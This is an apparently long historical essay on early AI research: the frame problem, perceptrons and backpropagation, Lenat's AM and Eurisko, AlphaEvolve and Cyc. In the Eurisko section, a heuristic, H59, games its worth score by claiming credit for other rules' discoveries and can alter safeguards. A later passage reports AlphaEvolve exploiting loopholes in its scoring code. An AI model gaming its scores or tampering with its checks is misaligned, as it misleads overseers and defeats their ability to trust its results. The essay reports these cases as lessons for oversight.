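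The words "if and only if" mean that the list of causes is complete. If people later discover that waiting in the rain ruins the powder, they cannot add this as a new fact, because it would contradict the old sentence. They have to rewrite the old sentence or have a program rewrite it.

Murray Shanahan kept circumscription but applied it to separate parts of the description. His method first minimises the effects of actions, using only the sentences that state those effects. None of them lists unloading a gun as an effect of waiting, so waiting has no such effect. The method adds the rule that facts persist only after this step, when a later shot can no longer change what waiting does. People can still add a new effect as a separate sentence, and the program then repeats the minimisation.

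The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved" by work of this kind. Logicians could now describe the effects of actions without an enormous number of frame axioms. But Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that successor state axioms solve the problem of representation and leave an "inferential" frame problem, which is how to compute the results. To fully describe the world after twenty actions, a program may still have to carry 1,000 facts through twenty steps, although almost none of them change. Thielscher's calculus addresses this by updating the state as a whole.

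The qualification problem is harder to solve. A successor state axiom for telephone calls still has to list the conditions under which dialling works. Circumscription lets a program assume that nothing unusual is wrong, but someone has to specify what counts as unusual and how it would affect the call.

Bar-Hillel's question about relevance is also still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there is one in the cup. It also matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf is now free if it is cleaning the cupboard. The builders could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then need a way to recognise the context. Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress in this. The philosopher Jerry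 Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences of their actions, so a robot need not find every relevant fact. A machine could conceivably meet this lower standard, but, as Fodor pointed out, its builders would still have to work out which facts it should consider. In a small world the builders choose the facts themselves, so this problem hardly arises. That is why good solutions for small worlds did not produce an Advice Taker.

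### McDermott's critique and the replies

In 1978 Patrick Hayes called for an all-out effort to write everyday knowledge in logic, starting with the behaviour of ordinary objects and liquids. His Naive Physics Manifesto proposed working out the facts first and writing the programs later. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) describes how the manifesto inspired a small group of researchers, to which he belonged, and explains why he had lost faith in the project. Reichgelt (1987) lists McDermott among the "logicists" under attack, together with McCarthy, Hayes, Robert Moore, James Allen and Jerry Hobbs.

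McDermott argued that the project made sense only if a large part of thinking was deduction, and that it was not. Someone who infers how a soda cup came to be empty is guessing among possible causes. People also act on plans they could never prove will work. If most reasoning is not deduction, he thought, researchers cannot tell whether they have written down the right facts by checking what follows from them, and they need a program that uses the facts. The people who started Cyc in the 1980s went ahead anyway with writing down common sense on a very large scale.

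The journal printed replies along with the paper. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, began by comparing disillusioned logicists to ex-Communists, though he thought McDermott was too reasonable to fit the comparison fully. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott. He considered reasoning an activity, so the inferences worth making depend on what the reasoner wants. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose" depending on their motives. But he thought McDermott was too pessimistic in concluding that researchers had no choice but to start programming. They could still specify an agent's knowledge first, as long as they included its preferences and plans.

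McCarthy made several concessions in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He thought Hayes's version of naive physics was on the wrong track. He also admitted that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know independently of how they use it, and that even toy worlds still posed serious unsolved problems. In 1958, he had told Bar-Hillel that solving the problems of a toy example would make the rest easy.

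McCarthy's main defence was that logic was "the only game in town". To beat the logicists, he wrote, someone would have to find a much better method that was not logic in disguise. He bet that anyone who devised a formalism for expressing general common sense in a form people could communicate would end up reintroducing most of logic. The lack of a good alternative is a fair reason to continue a research programme, but it is not evidence that the programme will succeed. Neural networks later became the alternative. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025), a logician's account of the change, describes how large language models replaced symbolic approaches to language. Nobody wrote these models' common sense down in logic. McCarthy could still have said that people cannot read or correct the knowledge inside such a network sentence by sentence.

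### Would faster inference have helped?

Deduction was also slow. By 1969 Cordell Green had used a general theorem prover to answer questions and make plans from facts written in logic, much as McCarthy had proposed. But such provers faced a combinatorial explosion of possible deductions, most of them useless. For example, McCarthy's airport premises allow the program to deduce that the traveller can walk from the desk to the desk.

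In the early 1980s the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which relied heavily on faster deduction. According to Avigad, it aimed to build massively parallel computers based on logic as a foundation for expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules as MYCIN did. The project brought new optimism to symbolic AI, but scepticism had returned by the end of the decade. Neural networks and large collections of data later replaced expert systems.

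The project was only an indirect test of the Advice Taker, because an expert system covers one subject and its builders decide which facts to include. Its fate is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine could reason from general common sense. But speed was probably not the main thing the Advice Taker lacked. Faster hardware helps little against a combinatorial explosion. It would have helped with carrying facts forward through a long plan, but no prover, however fast, can derive the outcome of the Yale shooting from axioms that allow two outcomes, or complete the telephone proof without a premise that the telephone is still there.

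## The perceptron: a learning machine rejected and later revived

In 1958, the year McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed a machine that would learn from examples, without needing written facts. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presents the machine as a simplified nervous system that illustrates properties of intelligent systems in general. By 1970 most AI researchers had dismissed the perceptron and every other kind of neural network, but networks descended from it now dominate the field.

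### A machine without written rules

A perceptron has three kinds of units. The first kind form a "retina" of points that are either on or off. The second kind, association units, each receive signals from a random selection of these points and fire if the signals reach a threshold. The third kind, response units, add up the association units' signals and give the answer. Training changes only how strongly the association units influence the response units. The first machine, the Mark I, had a retina of 20 by 20 points, 512 association units and 8 response units.

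Rosenblatt thought that earlier models of the brain were too much like wiring diagrams, with each circuit designed for a particular function. Real nervous systems differ from one individual to the next, and he assumed that their connections are largely random at birth. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart write that Rosenblatt thought it easier to specify a physical system and find out what it does than to specify intelligent behaviour and design a system to produce it. Anyone who can read can supply examples of a handwritten A, even though hardly anyone can write down a rule for recognising one.

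The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work on the perceptron, announced it to the press in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a computer that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the press demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to identify whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 of 100 trials right.

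This was an easy test. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the perceptron classified two figures as similar if they covered much the same part of the retina. It could not have distinguished triangles from squares of about the same size if both had appeared on either side at random.

Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but in 1959 he himself described the perceptron as a machine "capable of having original ideas". He was more careful in his 1958 paper, where he wrote that instructions such as "Name the object left of the square" were generally too difficult for a perceptron, and that recognising relationships seemed to require a system "more advanced in principle".

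### The learning rule

Rosenblatt's first paper mostly discussed schemes that strengthened whichever units were active. The rule that became standard corrects errors. For a response unit with two inputs, it works like this. The unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (each 0 or 1) and w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of their connections, called weights. Its output y is 1 if this sum is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. After each example, the trainer compares y with the desired output d and makes these changes:

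- Each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ + (d − y)xᵢ.
- The threshold t becomes t − (d − y).

If the output is right, d − y is zero and nothing changes. If the unit did not fire when it should have, the weights of the active inputs go up by 1 and the threshold goes down by 1. If it fired when it should not have, the changes are reversed.

Logical "or" makes a good first exercise. The output should be 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose both weights and the threshold start at 0, and the trainer goes through the four examples in that order again and again. The unit makes four mistakes:

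| Pass | Input | Sum and threshold | Output | Desired | New w₁, w₂, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0, the unit gets every example right and the rule makes no more changes.

Rosenblatt claimed that if any weights and threshold give the right answer for every example, the rule finds suitable ones after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, a former classmate of his at the Bronx High School of Science, did not believe this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem. Minsky then began to wonder about the problems for which no suitable weights exist.

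### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the simplest such problem. The output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This gives four requirements:

- For (0, 0) the output is 0, so t must be at least 0.
- For (1, 0) the output is 1, so w₁ must be greater than t.
- For (0, 1) the output is 1, so w₂ must be greater than t.
- For (1, 1) the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ must be at most t.

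By the second and third requirements, w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the fourth requirement, so no weights meet all the requirements, and the learning rule never stops making corrections.

A single unit can only split a graph of the four possible input pairs along a straight line and output 1 on one side of it. No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a single unit cannot output 1 for only the first two. This limitation is minor with two inputs, where a unit can still compute 14 of the 16 possible functions, but with four inputs it can compute only 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%.

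Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, which researchers call a hidden unit, solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are 1, and then sends −2 to the output unit. If each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, the sums for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the output unit then fires only when exactly one input is 1, as required. J. K. Hawkins explained both the limitation and this remedy in a 1961 review article, adding that nobody had found a general way to train hidden units.

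### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's complete machine could sometimes compute exclusive-or, because an association unit connected to both points might happen to act as the hidden unit. With enough association units, each connected to the whole retina, a perceptron can compute any function of the image. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert therefore analysed perceptrons in which each association unit was connected to only part of the retina. They argued that the design was interesting only if it combined results from many small parts of the picture into a decision about the whole.

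Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot make some judgements by combining local observations. One example is parity, or whether the number of active points on the retina is odd or even. To compute parity, at least one association unit must be connected to every point on the retina. Exclusive-or is parity for two points.

Another is connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece. For example, a figure might have three long horizontal bars, one above another. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and another stroke does the same at the right end. The figure is in one piece if one stroke goes up and the other goes down, but if both go the same way, one bar is separate from the other two.

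Suppose each association unit takes input from only a small circle of the image, so that none covers both ends of the figure. Let s be the weighted sum when both strokes go up. Turning the left stroke down changes the sum by a, and turning the right stroke down changes it by b. For the perceptron to answer correctly, s + a and s + b must be above the threshold, while s and s + a + b must not be. This is impossible because both pairs add up to 2s + a + b. It is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

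Minsky and Papert also showed that an ordinary computer program solves these problems easily. H. D. Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people, like perceptrons, are bad at them. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. His reply was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but not as a machine meant to go beyond human vision.

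The book's theorems are about perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert gave only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which they said researchers should try to confirm or reject. They allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks.

### From the theorem to the verdict

AI researchers widely took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Its proofs are valid, but they cover only one version of the design. Applying them to a network with several trained layers means relying on Minsky and Papert's intuition, because the book has no theorem for that case. Rosenblatt's colleagues saw this at the time. Block wrote that the simple perceptron was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron".

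Dreyfus and Dreyfus blame the book's tone, which suggested much more than the book demonstrated, and a philosophical tradition that made reasoning with symbols seem like the core of intelligence. Papert (1988) offered his own explanation in *One AI or Many*, after networks had come back into fashion. He retold the story as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. The artificial sister wants the Defense Department's research money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other. He also said that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons could do, and that researchers had misused it because they wanted universal verdicts. But he admitted to some hostility, and to having wanted to stop money from going to misleading applications of networks. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had said that the book "put a stop to" papers on perceptrons.

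Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the verdict against the perceptron to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. He starts from the view that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so his conclusion that alliances settled this one is partly built into his method. The dates he collected are more persuasive because they don't depend on that view.

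### Did the book end the research?

In the common story, research on neural networks was thriving until *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. In fact, two of the three main American groups that Olazaran studied had already left the field:

- Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried to train networks with several layers and, in Widrow's words, "never succeeded". Around 1965 the group turned to antennas and signal filters, where its learning rule for single units worked very well.
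- The group at the Stanford Research Institute also failed to train more than one layer. Its funding ran out in 1966, and it went on to build the robot Shakey with symbolic methods.
- Rosenblatt carried on, but he had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared, according to Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research. That office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, which favoured symbolic AI, could give millions. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

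The book may still have had some influence before 1969. Minsky had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961, he and Papert were circulating drafts by about 1965, and he had consulted for the group at the Stanford Research Institute. But members of both groups that left said they had been unable to train several layers, and Widrow considered the theorems irrelevant to the networks he was working on. I think the failure to train several layers did more to end the early research than the book did. The book then made the research much harder to restart, because newcomers believed that someone had proved the problem hopeless.

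### Training several layers

The perceptron rule needs a desired output for each unit it trains. The examples give one for the output unit, but not for the hidden units. The trainer also cannot tell whether a small change to a weight was in the right direction, because the threshold usually keeps the change from affecting the output. Widrow tried changing as few first-layer units as possible until the final answer was right. This worked in small experiments, but he had no general rule.

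Backpropagation solves the problem by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Every small change in a weight then has a small effect on the output, and calculus gives its size. Suppose a hidden unit receives the input x through a weight v, produces h, and passes it to the output unit through a weight w. The output is y and should be d. With the usual curve, training takes three steps:

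1. Compute the output unit's error signal, e = (d − y) × y(1 − y). The factor y(1 − y) is the slope of the curve, which measures how sensitive the unit is to a small change.
2. Pass the signal back through the connection to get the hidden unit's error signal, f = e × w × h(1 − h).
3. Add r × e × h to w and r × f × x to v, where r is a number that sets the size of the steps.

For example, if y is 0.6, d is 1, h is 0.8 and w is 2, then e is 0.096 and f is about 0.031. If x and r are both 1, w rises by about 0.077 and v by about 0.031. This gives the hidden unit a correction, although nobody specified what it should have produced. The same calculation works for any number of layers.

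Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his doctoral thesis in 1974, but few people noticed. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, and their examples included networks that learned exclusive-or and parity. Backpropagation lacks the perceptron's guarantee of success because training can get stuck at weights that are not the best. Minsky and Papert were right to doubt that the guarantee would extend to more layers, though they mistakenly expected work on multilayer networks to be unproductive.

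In the perceptron, the fixed connections to the association units determined which features of a picture the machine could use. Backpropagation trains these earlier connections too, so a network can develop its own representation of a problem, whereas the General Problem Solver (GPS) needed a person to write one.

### Data and computing power

By the 1980s researchers had other reasons to reconsider networks. Symbolic AI had made little progress with speech and everyday reasoning, and computer designers had become interested in machines that carry out many operations at once. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, yet people recognise things in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore recognise things in fewer than a hundred successive steps, which is possible only if many neurons work in parallel.

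Computers were still far too slow to simulate the brain. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski estimated that doing so in real time would take at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. He expected that much computing power to cost $3 million by about 2015.

Large collections of examples and cheap parallel processors eventually made much bigger networks practical. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs, using backpropagation and two graphics processors of a type made for video games. The network had about 60 million adjustable weights, compared with at most 4,096 in the Mark I. The 2012 network learned which features to look for without researchers specifying them. It beat its competitors by a wide margin at naming what was in a photograph, and much of computer vision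 soon switched to the same approach.

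## AM and Eurisko: programs that search for new concepts and rules

While neural networks were out of favour, Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote a symbolic program that formed its own concepts. The program, AM, started from elementary set theory and developed the concepts of numbers and primes. Lenat meant its successor, Eurisko, to find new heuristics as well, including heuristics for finding heuristics. A program that did this reliably could start with a beginner's knowledge of almost any subject and reach expert level on its own.

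### How AM worked

In his thesis, *AM* (1976), Lenat treated mathematical discovery as heuristic search. The program defined concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures that connected them. It had no theorem to prove and could not have proved one.

The program began with 115 concepts, as Lenat (1979) explains in *AM article for AI Handbook*. Each had a record with 25 slots for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, and most of the slots were empty at the start. Lenat also wrote 243 heuristics. A task consisted of filling one slot of one concept, for example finding examples of prime numbers. AM kept its tasks on a ranked list called the agenda and repeated this cycle:

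1. Take the task with the highest rating.
2. Collect the heuristics stored with the concept and with more general concepts.
3. Run them until the task's allowance of time and memory is used up. A heuristic can fill in a slot, define a new concept, or put a new task on the agenda together with a reason for doing it.
4. Go back to the agenda.

AM rated each task based on the reasons for proposing it. If several heuristics proposed the same task for different reasons, AM took all the reasons into account. It also gave a bonus to tasks similar to the previous one, which kept it on one subject for a while.

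Lenat once made AM alternate between the best task and a random one. This only halved AM's speed, but people watching it no longer found it credible as a rational researcher. Their impression that AM was intelligent had depended heavily on the order of its tasks.

### From equality to numbers

Under one of AM's heuristics, if a predicate (a true-or-false test) fails at least ten times as often as it succeeds, a less strict version might be more interesting. Two sets picked at random are hardly ever equal, so AM tried to generalise equality.

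Lisp stores a set as a list, and a short Lisp function can test whether two lists are equal:

- If either list is empty, the answer is yes only if both are.
- Otherwise, the answer is yes if the first elements are equal and the rest of the two lists pass this same test.

Deleting the condition that the first elements are equal leaves a function that removes one element at a time from both lists and returns true if they run out together. It therefore tests whether the two lists have the same length. For (a, b) and (c, d), it compares (b) with (d), then two empty lists, and returns true. For (a, b) and (c, d, e), it eventually compares an empty list with (e) and returns false.

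AM next used a heuristic called CANONIZE, which took a strict predicate and a looser one and looked for a way to transform objects so that any two that passed the looser test would also pass the strict one. When the strict test was equality and the looser one was having the same length, the solution was to replace every element with the same symbol, T. Both (a, b) and (c, d) then become (T, T). AM made a concept of these collections of Ts, and Lenat named it "Numbers". Joining two Ts to three Ts gives five Ts, so joining these collections was equivalent to adding numbers.

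In number theory, AM found multiplication, divisors and primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. When it restricted addition to primes, it found Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Within a couple of hours it had defined about 300 new concepts, roughly half of them well known to mathematicians. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, which is hard to reconcile with the later figure.

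### What Lenat supplied

The name "Numbers" was significant because AM had only a type of list with one repeated symbol, which a person recognised as the natural numbers. Both AM and Eurisko contained large blocks of code for naming new concepts, but most of the names this code produced were combinations of old ones. Lenat (1983) says in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that the programs often prompted a human for better names.

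The starting concepts also helped AM discover arithmetic. They included the bag, a collection in which the same element can occur more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs of addition and multiplication. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance for this reason.

AM's progress did not last. Its first concepts had definitions a couple of lines of Lisp long, but later definitions ran to half a page, and changing them seldom produced anything useful. Its heuristics also stayed the same. They came from set theory and general mathematical practice, and AM could not find the more specific rules that a number theorist uses. Lenat thought this was the main obstacle and set out to remove it with Eurisko.

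### Why did AM work at all?

In August 1984, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a critique of AM, followed by a reply. The critics, Ritchie and Hanna (1984), treated Lenat's program as an example of a wider problem. They said AI researchers were building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory in them, which gave others nothing stable to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance" and argued that the published description could not account for the results.

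The step from equality to same length illustrates the difficulty. A program could "generalise the predicate" in many ways, such as by deleting either condition in the second rule or replacing "and" with "or". In his handbook article, Lenat says only that AM created several new predicates, one of which "happens to mean" that two things have the same length. A reader cannot tell from this whether a general rule produced the useful change or Lenat had written the code with that change in mind.

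Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed AM's success to a close fit between Lisp and mathematics. Many mathematical ideas can be written as short functions in Lisp, so a small change to one of these functions often produces another idea that makes sense. For example, AM's test for a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its elements are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a reasonable concept.

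Lenat had already written in 1983 that AM had really been exploring small Lisp functions, and that in this light its success looked "much more like a fluke". The explanation is plausible, but it concedes part of the criticism. It attributes much of AM's power to the programming language, whereas the thesis had presented the heuristics as the source.

### Haase's reconstruction

Kenneth Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested these explanations by building a similar program, Cyrano. He wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1986) that his first version duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. This is decent evidence that AM's methods produced real results. It does not show that the published description was sufficient, because Haase had also talked to Lenat and spent some hours using Eurisko. We also don't know whether Cyrano fell short because the description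 had gaps or because the program was still at an early stage.

Haase considered Lenat and Brown's analysis correct but incomplete. Multiplication was one change away from AM's starting functions, and the function that lists a number's divisors was five away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. But because of the combinatorial explosion, it would also have found a great many useless functions. Haase thought AM's real achievement was that it turned some of its results into concepts, such as numbers and primes, and then used those concepts as starting points.

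Haase (1987) also reports in *Discovery Systems* that the most important of these steps was less general than it seemed. AM used CANONIZE only once, to get from lists to numbers. Lenat described it as working on any pair of suitable predicates, but the code recognised only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing elements. It could not work on the numbers it had just produced. Haase's remedy was to require that a program be able to use every concept it forms to form further ones.

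This finding supports Ritchie and Hanna on an important point, since all of AM's number theory depended on that step. Haase called their criticism careful, although he thought it might reflect a theorist's impatience with experimenters. He also praised Lenat for studying his own program's failure when most AI researchers moved on after a few good examples. Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, was harsher, calling AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's experiment with random tasks was a step in that direction, but a proper study would have removed heuristics one at a time to see which discoveries disappeared.

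### Eurisko: heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat's first idea, in 1976, was to treat heuristics as another subject for AM to explore. Each heuristic would be a concept with its own record, and other heuristics could modify it just as they modified the concept of equality.

The results were terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, and these were often more than a page of Lisp. Random changes to code that long nearly always broke it, as Friedberg had found with his programs. Over six years, Lenat split the conditions and actions into dozens of specialised slots, until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Small changes then began to produce sensible heuristics again.

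For example, Eurisko once generalised a heuristic called H12 because another rule recommended generalising any heuristic that had often been useful. H12 had a quick first test for whether it might be relevant, with several conditions joined by "and". Eurisko replaced "and" with "or". The new version passed the quick test much more often but was relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and gave each only some chance of being followed. It kept two of them based on records of their performance, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

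Lenat reported results in eight areas, among them mathematics, Lisp programming, simulated evolution and the design of three-dimensional computer chips. They were uneven:

- In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. Two hundred were interesting, and 11 of these were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, which was what AM had lacked.
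- In chip design, it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. About one candidate in 500 was interesting.
- In Lisp programming, it made occasional improvements to its own code, but most of its attempts to specialise the code introduced bugs. Whenever it changed the part that controlled its own operation, the result was a bug.

Eurisko also contained very general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, but few of these produced a useful result. Lenat found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for a new situation, which agrees with Newell's view that general methods tend to be weak.

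### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible designs. The battles needed little tactical skill, so fleet design usually decided the winner.

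Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and compared winners with losers. It derived design rules from the differences, checked them against earlier battles, and used them to guide further changes. Its most general rule was to choose a value near the extreme but not at it.

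At the 1981 national tournament in San Mateo, California, most players brought about twenty big ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle against 20 ships, Eurisko had 81 ships left after the first exchange of fire and its opponent had 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 and its opponent had one. Most of the later opponents resigned early, and Eurisko won the tournament.

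The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove the oddities the fleet had used. Eurisko designed a different fleet, of fast ships with no armour, and won again. Lenat retired it after the organisers threatened to abolish the tournament if it won a third time.

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. He credited Eurisko with all the innovative designs and with recognising the importance of most of them. Eurisko had run for 1,300 hours of computer time, and after every twelve hours or so Lenat deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. The percentages are his impression, since he never ran the program for the same length of time without intervening.

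The designs also depended on flaws in the game. For example, a hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real navies. He thought Eurisko's lack of common sense helped it here, since human players imitated real warfare. The same lack would seriously handicap a general system in most other work. In his next project, Cyc, Lenat tried to supply common sense directly.

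### A heuristic that took credit for others' work

Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000 according to how useful it had been. One of the first it created, H59, quickly rose to 999. Lenat could not see why, so he monitored it and found that whenever another rule produced a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it. In another run, Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all heuristics that the machine had created. That heuristic was one of the first to be deleted, which solved the problem.

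The fix for H59 limited the original ambition by putting part of the program off limits to its own changes. A program that can rewrite its own standard of success may improve its score without improving its work. But if the program can't change that standard, a person has to make sure it measures the right thing. Eurisko was later used as evidence in a debate about self-improving machines between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

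### The recovery of the source code

For four decades, hardly anyone could check these accounts. Lenat guarded Eurisko's code closely, and in later years he told people who asked for it that he had kept no copy. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found them in an online archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computers. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) reports that the archive held files for AM, Eurisko and the Traveller game. The files had been password-protected while Lenat was alive.

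Another programmer soon got Eurisko to run "with almost no changes" on Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system it used. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 published this version with instructions, and the Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirms that it works.

So Eurisko was a real program, and anyone can now inspect its heuristics. Its achievements are less certain. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports a rerun that produces the winning fleets, and judging Lenat's estimate of how much credit the program deserved would require a rerun without his regular weeding. The archive may also lack the last version, because he did much of the later work on machines at Xerox. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame notes that one of AM's main files is much newer than the rest, so reconstructing the program in the thesis may require an older version.

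### AlphaEvolve: better changes, but a score from outside

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that also searches by changing programs. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores each version. AlphaEvolve then gives a large language model some of the best versions so far and prompts it to suggest changes. The system tests each new version and keeps the promising ones for the next round.

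AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers and also works for complex numbers. The method taught in school takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

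AlphaEvolve largely avoids the problem that stopped AM. AM changed definitions without regard to their meaning, which worked only while the definitions were short and Lisp happened to suit the subject. AlphaEvolve uses a language model trained on a huge amount of human code and mathematics, which can propose sensible changes to a long program. Lenat spent six years dividing heuristics into slots to get a similar effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, uses a language model to change the agent's own code.

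AM had to choose which concepts were worth pursuing, and it chose badly once its heuristics no longer suited the subject. AlphaEvolve leaves such choices to its user, who picks the problem and supplies the test for a better answer. Lenat noted a related limit in 1983, when he advised that discovery programs work only in subjects where they can carry out or simulate their own experiments.

A faulty test can also mislead the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, applied to 67 mathematical problems, sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. Like Lenat with H59, the researchers had to find and close the loopholes.

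## Cyc: common sense entered by hand

Lenat blamed the limits of AM and Eurisko on how little knowledge they started with. In 1984 he left Stanford University for Austin, Texas, to build a program containing the knowledge that everybody shares, which he named Cyc, after "encyclopedia". He hypothesized that programs are brittle, failing badly as soon as a problem falls outside their speciality, because they lack common sense. He thought that if people entered enough common sense by hand, the program could learn the rest by reading.

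Cyc's funding came from a consortium of American companies, including Motorola and Kodak, that feared Japan would take over the computer market. The consortium supported the project for ten years, until Lenat's group became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994 (*Wise Up, Dumb Machine*, Stanford Magazine, 2002).

### The argument for entering knowledge by hand

Lenat wrote the fullest statement of his case with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to build Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, began with the claim that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because it has specific knowledge about that task. Their best evidence was the number of possible structures Dendral had to consider for one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, as its builders added knowledge:

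| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

A program doesn't need to search when only one candidate solution is left. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough to make a program competent at many narrow tasks, and that this explained the success of expert systems.

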